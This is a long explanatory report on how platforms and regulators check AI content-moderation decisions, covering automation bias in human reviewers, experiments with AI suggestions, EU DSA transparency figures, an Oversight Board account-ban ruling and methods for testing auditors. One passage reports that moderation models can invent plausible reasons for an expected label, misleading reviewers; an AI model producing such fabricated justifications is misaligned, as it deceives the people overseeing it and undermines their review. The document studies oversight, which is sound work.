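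Some effects in the review are very large. When an AI gave 27 radiologists wrong assessments of mammograms, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent in the most experienced group and from 80 to 20 percent in the least experienced. More experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a wrong warning, but all the groups missed about as much when the AI failed to warn them. In separate visual search experiments, people found it harder to notice a target the software had missed than to reject a false alarm. If moderation works the same way, showing auditors the machine's verdict will make them more likely to overlook wrongful removals, and even more likely to overlook violations the machine missed.

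People who see a verdict first also tend to look for evidence that fits it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees a hate speech score of 0.94 may read an ambiguous joke as an insult. Without the score, the same reviewer might have checked the thread and found two friends teasing each other. Romeo and Conti describe experiments on judging a defendant's guilt, in which people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. A single number may also discourage checking. In a hiring experiment with 93 people, participants examined candidates less thoroughly when the software gave one overall score than when it gave separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse.

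Rare errors are hard to find, even for a motivated reviewer. On the invented platform, about one in 520 of the posts left up is a miss. At 18 seconds a post, an auditor would read for more than two and a half hours between misses. Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial operators cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Deciding on every post probably keeps auditors more alert than watching a dial would, but they still give the same answer for hours. More accurate software makes this worse, because errors become rarer and people trust the software more.

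Time pressure makes reviewers more likely to follow the machine's verdict. In an experiment with 40 people, those who had less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, while those who had longer to study the problem beforehand relied more on their own judgement. Reviewers with a daily quota usually have little time to study a case before seeing the verdict or to decide afterwards.

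### Too much distrust

Reviewers can also reject correct decisions because they distrust the software. Romeo and Conti report that people whose first encounters with a system exposed its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 people, those who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those who knew a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those who knew the most struck the best balance. People's stated opinions of a system may not predict how they use it. In another experiment, radiologists rated advice as worse when it came from an AI but followed it anyway.

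Distrusting automated decisions can introduce as many errors as it corrects. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 removals, of which 100 are wrong. A suspicious reviewer catches 90 of the wrongful removals but also overturns 5 percent of the correct ones, restoring 45 violations. A trusting reviewer catches 60 and restores 9 violations. The trusting reviewer makes slightly fewer mistakes (49 against 55) but leaves four times as many wrongful removals in place. Auditors should therefore measure how often reviewers reject correct decisions as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

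### Experiments with lay participants

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, in which four suggestions were wrong.

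Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions only the drop in corrections of wrong values. The result shows that people are more reluctant to disagree with a machine when doing so takes more work.

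Detection depended far more on the kind of error than on the typing. Participants caught 82 percent of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77 percent of numbers copied from the wrong cell, but only 31 percent of errors that they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules. A similar error in moderation would be a removal that ignores an exception for satire or news reporting. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did showing three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start.

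A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct values. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, so doubting a suggestion was justified much more often than it would be on a platform where nine in ten removals are right.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied users who report illegal content, a right they have under the EU's Digital Services Act. The study recruited 489 people in Germany and kept 450 after exclusions. Each participant saw a feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each illegal post broke. A third of participants had no AI help, a third saw one AI-suggested provision with a short justification,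 and a third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Each participant with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on the other.

| | One suggestion with a justification | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

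The difference of 28 percentage points is large, especially since even the balanced version gave the wrong provision stronger arguments than the others. The balanced arguments helped more when the AI suggested a closely related but wrong provision than when it suggested an irrelevant one, which participants with a single suggestion could already reject more easily. The small difference in accuracy when the AI was right may be due to chance.

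If that difference is real, the better design depends on how often the AI errs. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the single suggestion would produce about 85 correct answers in 100 and the balanced arguments about 82. The balanced arguments would produce more correct answers only if the AI were wrong more than about 14 percent of the time. A company that wants the most correct decisions might therefore reasonably prefer the single suggestion, but an auditor looking for the AI's mistakes should not.

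Although choices improved, coders found no reliable difference in quality between the three groups' written explanations. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92 percent of the people who saw balanced arguments still asked for severe action against the post, compared with 82 percent of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference may also be due to chance.

In the third experiment, reported in *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to settle disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Each person judged 70 disputes, and half of the participants also saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. The researchers had added cues to many disputes, such as an appeal to platform rules, a threat or an offer of compensation, to see whether these would shift people's sympathies.

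Without suggestions, five of the ten cues moved participants towards the merchant. The suggestions weakened four of these effects, probably because they directed attention back to the facts of the dispute, but strengthened the effect of citing platform rules. Citing an outside authority had made no significant difference without suggestions. With them, participants tended to favour whichever side cited one, and shifted towards the merchant overall. The citation was an empty link that nothing had verified, but one participant said it seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI".

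The experiment was small and tested many cues, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. The researchers based the "AI" suggestions on verdicts and reasons from Dianping's volunteer reviewers. The results suggest that decent advice can correct some human biases, but they don't show how people would respond to bad advice, because the researchers did not test deliberately wrong suggestions.

### Do professional reviewers behave differently?

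Paid online participants do not know a platform's policy, have never done the work before and lose little by being wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six.

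The most relevant experiment on professional moderators is fairly reassuring. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 moderators from Snapchat each judge 2,400 English posts. They saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the allegedly harmful words marked and labelled. In each set, 10 percent of the posts broke no rule, and another 10 percent broke a rule but had a wrong explanation if one was shown. Seeing a rule or marked words did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on the acceptable posts or those with wrong explanations.

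The moderators may have resisted the wrong flags because they could judge a short post at a glance and saw an acceptable one about once every ten posts. The experiment did not test how they would handle much rarer errors, long videos or violations that nobody had flagged. The measure of accuracy was also imperfect, because crowdworkers supplied the answers that were treated as correct, and they may know less about hate speech than the moderators do.

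The radiologists were also professionals, and wrong advice still misled them badly. Mammograms are often ambiguous even to specialists, so the difficulty of a case may matter as much as whether the person judging it is a professional. Experiments with lay people are probably a good guide to the kinds of mistakes professional reviewers make, but not to how often they make them. Reviewers are likely to resemble lay participants most when they judge slang they don't know, a language they read poorly or a rule they rarely apply. If they lose practice because software decides most cases, more of their work will resemble these cases.

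### When explanations help

An explanation helps if it makes the decision easier to check. If the software marks the exact words it treats as a threat, or the second of a video in which a weapon appears, the reviewer can look at that evidence and decide. The Snapchat moderators averaged 18.1 seconds a post and were 1.3 seconds faster with marked words. The general policy text saved no time, and 80 percent of the moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers under some conditions, particularly when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use.

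An explanation can do harm by pointing only to what the software flagged. In a study of 92 radiologists, AI highlighting of suspicious areas on mammograms improved accuracy when the AI was right and led to too many diagnoses when it was wrong. Romeo and Conti suggest that the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A moderator who sees a slur marked in red may likewise miss that the writer belongs to the group the slur targets and is using the word about themselves.

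A fluent written reason is harder to resist than a highlight because it reads as if somebody has already considered the policy. Suppose a model writes that a post "demeans a protected group by comparing its members to insects". This may accurately describe words in the post but omit that the writer was quoting them to condemn them. The reviewer finds the words in the post and approves the removal. Liu and colleagues found that moderation models can invent plausible reasons for an expected label, so this is a practical risk. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier research in which wrong explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

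Adding more explanation does not reliably solve the problem. In the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, complex explanations overloaded people, very simple ones misled them most when the AI was wrong, and offering several formats did not help them spot errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, also found it difficult to help judges who could see the output of a system that was usually right. For moderation, the most useful explanation probably marks the evidence and names the exceptions the reviewer still has to rule out. In an audit, the reviewer should see this explanation only after recording a judgement.

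### Comparing the review designs

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then see the verdict | The verdict shaping the first judgement | An extra step; reviewers may cling to their first answer |
| Hide the verdict throughout | Deference to the verdict | Any help the software could have given |
| Show evidence for and against | Settling on the only option offered | More reading, and the software still chooses the evidence |
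| Require a written reason | Decisions that nobody can trace or question later | Time, and fewer objections if only objections need a reason |
| Add a second independent review | One person's lapses deciding the result | Twice the work |

Judging a case before seeing the machine's decision leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without its influence. In an experiment with 199 people, participants relied less on wrong recommendations with this design, and with two others that made them think before accepting advice, than when the recommendations were simply explained. They liked these designs less because they took more effort. In medical experiments, doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much later because it had agreed with them. Showing the AI's answer first led to more accurate diagnoses overall, but it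 also increased the influence of wrong advice.

That makes it reasonable for reviewers to judge difficult cases in the daily queue before they see the software's verdict, which can still help them afterward. The company should keep the reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the verdict. If reviewers change their answers 100 times after seeing it, and a later check finds that 60 of the changes were wrong, showing the verdict causes more errors than it corrects.

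For an audit sample, it is better to hide the verdict throughout, because the purpose is to measure the software rather than to benefit from its help. Removing the score from the screen is not enough. If the sample contains only removals, every auditor knows what the software decided. The organisation should mix removed posts with posts left up and remove other clues, such as user reports, warning labels and automatic blurring that appears only on flagged images. It can mix the posts in any proportion as long as it weights the results afterwards. Once all their answers are on record, auditors can see the verdicts, which they need to work out why the software went wrong.

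A written reason helps whoever examines the decision later, but it's weak protection against automation bias. In the illegal content experiment, all participants had to identify the legal elements and quote evidence from the post, yet those with a single suggestion chose correctly only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. The experiment had no group that gave no reasons, so the requirement may have helped a little. A company that asks for reasons should ask for them on approvals as well as objections. Requiring them only for objections creates the same incentive to agree that Beck and colleagues created with their typing requirement.

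A second review works well only if it is independent. Suppose each of two reviewers overlooks 20 percent of the software's errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 percent of the errors will escape both. If both see the software's verdict and accept the same plausible mistakes, close to 20 percent may still escape. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who saw the same suggestions can overstate how good their answers are. At 18 seconds a post, the 11,000-post audit of posts left up would take each reader about 55 hours, so a second reading is practical there. It would take far too long for every post in a large queue.

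Warnings are easier to introduce than any of these designs. Under the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be aware of automation bias. In the hiring experiment, participants checked more thoroughly after learning that the system could make mistakes. Stressing their responsibility for the result had no significant effect, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to influence the bias, so the evidence on accountability is mixed. Warnings are worth giving, but they cannot replace hiding the system's verdict from reviewers during an audit.

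### Signs that review has become a formality

If reviewers agree with the software almost every time, they may be missing its mistakes. On the invented platform, reviewers who check every removal and judge well should reject about 10 percent. If they reject only 0.5 percent, they are missing at least 95 of every 100 wrongful removals. But the same rate of agreement would be normal in a queue of obvious spam where the software is right 99.5 percent of the time. Reviewers may also sincerely agree with a wrong decision, for example if the software was trained on their past decisions and repeats their misreading of a rule. Near-constant agreement is most suspicious on posts near the threshold, where the software's confidence is low.

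Very short decision times are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem. When the Snapchat moderators saw only the post, the fastest averaged 6.6 seconds and the slowest 45, so a professional who decides in six seconds may simply be quick. Reviewers also work fast when a queue contains many near-identical posts. Comparing the decision time with the length of the material is more informative. A reviewer can confirm a violation in the first five seconds of a ten-minute video, but cannot establish in five seconds that the whole video is acceptable. Long decision times don't guarantee care either. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong.

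Appeals that never succeed are another warning sign, especially if an audit has found many wrongful removals. With few appeals, though, the absence of reversals may be luck. If 10 percent of appealed removals were wrong, about one in eight batches of 20 appeals would contain none. Users with good cases may not bother to appeal, or software may already have restored the clearest mistakes. Reviewers may also recognise the errors but lack the authority to reverse them, or have to fill in a long form for each reversal.

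To find out whether seeing the software's verdict sways reviewers, a company can hide it on a random share of posts in the ordinary queue and compare the decisions. If reviewers reject 9 percent of the software's removals when they cannot see the verdict and 2 percent when they can, they are deferring to it. If they reject 2 percent either way, the software may be right about 98 percent of removals, or the reviewers may be unable to recognise its mistakes. To tell which, the company would need to mix in test cases with known answers.

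## Checking from outside: appeals, transparency reports and the law

A platform can test whether its reviewers defer to the software by hiding the software's decision from some of them. People outside the company can't run that test, so they depend on users' appeals, the figures platforms publish, and whatever regulators, auditors and dispute bodies can obtain.

### What an overturn rate reveals

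The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses. On the invented platform, software removes 90,000 posts a day, 9,000 of them wrongly. Suppose 10 percent of users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 4 percent of users whose posts were correctly removed do too. Reviewers reverse 80 percent of the wrongful removals they see and 5 percent of the correct ones.

| | Removed | Appealed | Reversed |
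|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 9,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Correct removals | 81,000 | 3,240 | 162 |
| Total | 90,000 | 4,140 | 882 |

Of the 4,140 appeals, 882 succeed, an overturn rate of 21 percent. These reversals amount to 1 percent of all removals, while the true error rate is 10 percent. After the appeals, 8,280 wrongful removals still stand and 162 posts that broke the rules are back up.

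An outsider sees only the bottom row, which could be the same for very different platforms. If the software had made 1,800 mistakes instead of 9,000, but half of the affected users had appealed, the platform could have published the same totals.

A falling overturn rate is just as hard to interpret. If reviewers began deferring to the software and reversed only 20 percent of the wrongful removals, the rate would drop to 8 percent, and the platform could present this as an improvement in its software. Suppose instead that a longer appeal form deterred half of all users who would have appealed. The overturn rate would stay at 21 percent, but reversals would fall by half, and a reader who divided reversals by removals would conclude that errors had halved.

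Overturn rates are most useful for comparing a platform with its own past, provided it has not changed how appeals work. A sudden rise in the rate for one rule or language is a good reason to audit a sample of those decisions. Comparisons between platforms are much weaker, because users may differ in how readily they appeal, and reviewers may differ in how readily they reverse decisions.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

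The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the source of much of what outsiders know about moderation on large platforms. These are its main provisions on checking decisions:

| Article | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Publish reports that include the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated moderation |
| 17 and 24 | Give affected users reasons, including any use of automation, and send the reasons to a public database without personal data |
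| 20 | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and not decide them solely by automated means |
| 21 | Cooperate with certified outside bodies that settle disputes |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year |
| 42 | Report moderation staff and accuracy figures for each official EU language |

Articles 37 and 42 apply only to very large services, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

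Article 20 also lets people who reported a post complain if the platform decides to leave it up. Complaints under the DSA can therefore reveal some missed violations, but only those that somebody reported.

The same article requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. For complaints it covers, Article 20 would therefore rule out a fully automated rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa Hospital case. A reviewer who approves the software's recommendation after two seconds may satisfy that wording, though not the stricter test in data protection law, which requires real influence over the decision. Counts of complaints and reversals aren't enough to determine whether reviewers meet either test, because they don't show how long reviewers spent or how often they disagreed with the software.

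Article 15 requires an error rate but sets no method for calculating it. For the first two years, platforms also chose their own report formats. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, with sections for complaints, accuracy and moderation staff. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the first reports on the template covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026. Very large platforms must report every six months, and other providers once a year.

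### The error rates platforms state

The template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall. The first three columns of figures below give the overall values that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The last column, calculated from those three, gives the share of tested posts that must have broken the rules if the figures are right.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
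|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |

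TikTok's recall, for example, means that its software misses about 6.2 of every 100 violations. Its precision means that in catching the other 93.8, the software also flags about 2.3 acceptable posts, for a total of 8.5 mistakes. TikTok's accuracy implies mistakes on 8.2 percent of all the posts tested, so the 100 violations must have come from a set of only about 104 posts.

Facebook's figures, and YouTube's for user content, imply that violations were about as rare as they might be across a whole platform, so both companies seem to have tested something like all posts. TikTok, X and Pinterest probably used posts that software or users had already flagged, in which case their recall leaves out every violation that nobody noticed. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may therefore be more informative than TikTok's 0.938, even though it is much lower. A regulator who ranked the platforms by recall could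 penalise those that had looked hardest for violations they had missed.

Snapchat's three figures cannot describe the same set of posts. A recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.94 allow at most about 11 mistakes per 100 posts, even if nearly every post is a violation, so accuracy should be at least 89 percent, but Snapchat's figure is 84. The mismatch may arise because the overall figures average separate results for many countries, and such averages need not be consistent with each other. The same caution applies to the other implied shares. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's first version about a month after publication, so anyone quoting its figures should say which version they used.

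The gap between YouTube's two recall figures more likely comes from different definitions or test sets than from software that works almost perfectly on advertisements and hardly at all on user content.

The breakdowns are hard to compare too. The DSA requires platforms to report accuracy by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported it by country. A figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, and a platform could make many errors in the least common of these without changing the figure much. X covered only seven languages, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. YouTube's staffing figures included 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language or explaining what they do.

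Anyone can use these reports to check whether a platform published the required figures and whether those figures are consistent with one another. Outsiders could compare platforms' error rates only if every platform sampled the same kind of posts and disclosed who judged them and how often those people agreed.

### Two records of the same decisions

The template uses the same categories as the public database of moderation decisions, so that people can check one against the other. The European Commission has said that people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms take in areas such as scams or the protection of minors.

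Trujillo and colleagues compared platforms' reports with the database and found large gaps. The comparison covered actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their rules in the second half of 2025. Facebook's totals were fairly close, with 172 million actions in its report and 184 million in the database. TikTok reported 259 million, but the database held 169 million. YouTube reported 30 million actions on user content, but the database held 170,000.

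Some of the gaps may come from labelling. Snapchat's report listed 2,961 actions that followed notices of illegal content, but the database had 1.76 million, perhaps because Snapchat filed ordinary user reports there as legal notices. Labelling can't explain everything, since Snapchat reported nearly 20 million actions taken on its own initiative but sent the database only 2.45 million records of any kind.

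The two sources also differ on whether a person was involved. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Pinterest reported a very high level of full automation but marked nearly all of its database records as only partly automated. X marked practically all of its records as involving no automation, which the researchers found implausible because the records showed X acting on content the same day users posted it. An outsider therefore can't reliably tell automated decisions from human ones, as they would need to do to estimate the software's error rate.

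Late records make it harder to notice a sudden surge of wrongful removals. Platforms are supposed to submit their reasons "without undue delay". Half of X's records arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and half of TikTok's more than 17 days. Even a researcher who checked the database every day might not learn of a two-hour fault until weeks later.

Trujillo and colleagues want automatic checks on transparency reports before platforms publish them. Simple checks would catch errors such as X reporting more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, or YouTube reporting 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

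### Auditors, dispute bodies and fines

The annual audit gives an outsider the best legal access. Under Article 37, the platform must let its auditor see all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor could in principle draw a random sample of decisions, hide the verdicts and have independent experts judge the posts, which no researcher using the public database can do.

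The law does not require that exercise, though. The auditor examines whether the platform complied with the DSA and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A platform can have a high error rate and still comply with the duty to publish it. In a useful audit report, the auditor would state how they tested the published figure and whether anyone judged the underlying posts again. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, although the DSA restricts other business between them. The platform may also remove confidential information from the published version of the report.

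The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX became subject to the audit duty in 2024 but had not published an audit by December 2025, so KPMG (2026) left them out of its comparison of audit reports.

Users who lose an internal complaint, or skip that step, can take the case to a certified dispute body. The body is independent and can review the case afresh, but its rulings do not bind the platform. Its cases are even less representative than those the platform's own appeal reviewers see. On the invented platform, reviewers reject 3,258 appeals a day, 180 of them from users whose posts were wrongly removed. If every rejected user went to a dispute body that judged perfectly, it would rule in favor of 5.5 percent of them.

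Missing posts can distort the result far more. Suppose the platform failed to supply the post in half of the cases and the body ruled for the user in all of those. Users would then win 53 percent of all cases, although the software had not changed. Appeals Centre Europe's results for suspended accounts have this problem, since most of them are default rulings.

Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Sekwenz and colleagues describe the first such fine, €120 million against X, and connect it with the blue checkmark, which misled users about which accounts X had verified. Trujillo and colleagues note that several open proceedings against major platforms involve alleged transparency failures. The fine against X gives little indication of how the Commission would treat a platform that published a misleading error rate.

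### Britain's codes of practice

The UK's Online Safety Act works largely through codes of practice written by Ofcom, the communications regulator. In its first codes on illegal content, published in December 2024, Ofcom asks large and higher-risk services to set targets for the accuracy and speed of their moderation decisions. It also asks them to train their moderators and to consider the languages of their British users when deciding how many people to employ.

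The codes do not require a person to confirm every removal. When software matches uploads against lists of known child abuse images, people should review an appropriate proportion of the matches under the codes. Each company decides that proportion, taking into account how accurate its software is. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the related duties, but it may use other measures if it can justify them.

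An accuracy target could make companies measure their errors regularly, which is an advantage over a law that requires only speed. But the company chooses the target and measures its own results, and the codes do not require it to publish either. Ofcom can demand internal records and appoint an expert to examine a service, so it could learn a good deal about a company's audit capacity, but users and researchers have to rely on what Ofcom decides to publish.

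### Why awareness of automation bias is not enough

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight than the DSA, but they apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list, though lawmakers could write similar rules for it.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that it requires awareness, when what matters is whether people rely less on the machine. A provider might add a warning to the instructions. A reviewer could read the warning, agree with it, and keep approving removals every few seconds because the daily quota leaves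 no time for anything else.

Warnings helped in the hiring experiment, but the provider can't control many causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, training and working conditions. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. A platform that bought its moderation model from another company would be the deployer, and its decisions about quotas might matter more than anything in the model's instructions.

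Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Article 14 as requiring measures that work, because the same article demands effective oversight. There is a reasonable case against also ordering companies to reduce the bias by a set amount, because researchers are still unsure which remedies work, and people pushed to distrust a system may reject its correct decisions. On a platform, reviewers could then restore threats as well as harmless posts.

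Enforcement would be difficult even with a stricter rule. One wrong approval does not prove that a reviewer deferred to the machine, since people also make mistakes on their own. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the timestamps of overseers' decisions for signs of inattention. The experts would also need to know the right decision, which is hard to establish in hiring, where providers, employers and courts may define fairness differently, and in moderation, when trained reviewers disagree about a post. Unlike an employer, a platform can show the same post to different reviewers with and without the machine's verdict. If the law required platforms to keep those results, outside experts would have much better evidence than timestamps.

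### The Oversight Board's ruling on account bans

The Oversight Board can examine an individual case more closely than a transparency report does. On 4 June 2026 it published its first decision on a permanent account ban. Meta had referred the case, which involved an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The five posts in the referral appeared between December 2024 and July 2025, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

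Two of the posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) found that these were credible threats and that Meta was right to ban the account. But Meta had not reviewed either post promptly. The journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company, who passed the case to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. It identified the two threats on the second review.

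Both threats were missed violations, so statistics on appeals against removals would not have included them. They also show that specialists can miss the most serious problem in a case sent to them. The Board added that someone without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse.

The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from users who said Meta had banned them without an explanation they understood or for a reason they thought was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Others said Meta rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without human review, or that paying for customer support did not get them useful help.

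These comments can't provide an error rate. People with a grievance had the most reason to write, and the Board calls many of the experiences anecdotal. Board member McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons. But when many people independently describe the same accusation, auditors have good reason to sample those bans as a separate group. Users can also observe directly that a rejection was instant, though this doesn't prove that software made the decision.

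The Oversight Board treated the case as a pilot and offered principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations. It wants users who appeal a ban to be able to explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and it wants companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It warns that an appeal achieves nothing if the company reruns the same automated process on the same information. On the invented platform, such appeals would give an overturn rate of zero, which a careless reader could mistake for perfect accuracy.

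The Board also wants companies to tell users what part automation played in a penalty and to publish clear rules. Meta states on one page that a 30-day restriction can follow five strikes, and on another that it can follow ten. An outsider checking whether Meta applied the right penalty could get two different answers.

Meta defended the ban and answered all of the Board's questions about the case, but its response to the principles is less clear. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* reported that it was uncertain whether the company would make substantial changes. McConnell credits Meta with already launching an AI assistant that can explain why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. The assistant could help users who receive no explanation, but it would not provide the human review that many of the commenters wanted.

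During the Board's consultation, members of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, proposed a stronger safeguard. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues say that a platform should ideally ban an established account run by a person only after human review, with a clear appeals process and time limits. They exclude other accounts because one person with a script can create hundreds a second, too many for any company to have people review. During a review, the platform could temporarily restrict the account if the risk to others justified it.

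The proposal puts human effort where mistakes harm users most, and it would give auditors a human judgement to examine for every such ban. Its value would depend on whether reviewers judged the account for themselves or approved the software's recommendation. Software would probably also have to identify which accounts were established and human, so a real person mistaken for a bot would lose the protection. Mandatory review of bans would not have helped the journalist, whose problem was that nobody had looked at the threats.

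Skeadas and colleagues also ask platforms to publish their AI errors and how often they reverse decisions. The Board's list for transparency reports covers the number of bans under each kind of rule, government requests, referrals to the police, and breakdowns by region and language. It does not include reversals, so a company could follow the list without revealing how many of its bans it later found to be wrong.

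## Testing whether reviewers can still find errors, and keeping them able

Auditors also make mistakes, which change the error rate that an audit reports. On the invented platform, 10 percent of removals are wrong. Suppose the auditors recognise 90 percent of the wrongful removals and mistake 5 percent of the correct ones for wrongful. In a sample of 1,000 removals, they would mark 90 of the 100 wrongful removals and 45 of the 900 correct ones as wrongful, so the audit would report an error rate of 13.5 percent.

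If the auditors then got so out of practice that they recognised only half of the wrongful removals, they would mark 50 of those and the same 45 correct removals as wrongful, and the audit would report an error rate of 9.5 percent. The software would be making as many mistakes as before, but the error rate reported to executives and regulators would have fallen by almost a third.

### Correcting for the auditors' mistakes

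A company that knows how often its auditors err can undo the distortion:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrongful removals the auditors recognise, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct removals they call wrong. The estimated share of removals that are wrongful is 10 percent both when the auditors are practised, (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5), and when they are out of practice, (9.5 − 5) / (50 − 5).

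The correction requires current rates. If the company still assumed 90 percent detection after the real figure had dropped to 50 percent, it would calculate an error rate of 5.3 percent, further from the true rate than the uncorrected 9.5 percent. Skipping the correction amounts to assuming perfect auditors, but *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023), a Google paper, describes human error as inherent in many audit procedures.

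The rates also have to be measured precisely. If the practised auditors called 5 of 100 correct removals wrong in a test, their real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent, so the corrected error rate could range from 13 percent down to 3 percent.

For posts left up, the correction hardly works. Only 0.19 percent of those posts are missed violations, so a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real misses. If a company estimated that rate at 5 percent when it was really 5.2 percent, its estimate of missed violations would be more than twice the true figure. A better approach is to send every apparent miss to a senior panel, which should remove most of the false alarms, and to use the test only to estimate how many misses the auditors overlooked.

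### Measuring what reviewers can find

Gan and Gan propose a test that would measure both rates. The company first specifies which error reviewers must look for and what they will see. For example, it might test whether they can recognise wrongful removals of Arabic news posts from the post and its thread, without the software's score. It then collects cases that the reviewers have not seen and that independent judges have already settled. If natural errors are too rare, it can plant known ones.

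Wrongful removals that a panel found in a random audit sample are better test cases than successful appeals. Some reviewer has already recognised the mistake in each successful appeal, so a test built from them would probably be too easy. Perhaps half of the cases should be ones that the software decided correctly. Without any correct decisions in the test, a reviewer who called every removal wrong would get a perfect score.

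One group of reviewers judges half of the set with the machine's verdict hidden and the other half with it showing. A second group judges the same set with the halves swapped, so that neither condition has the easier cases.

Gan and Gan combine the two rates into d-prime, a measure of how well somebody tells errors from correct decisions:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

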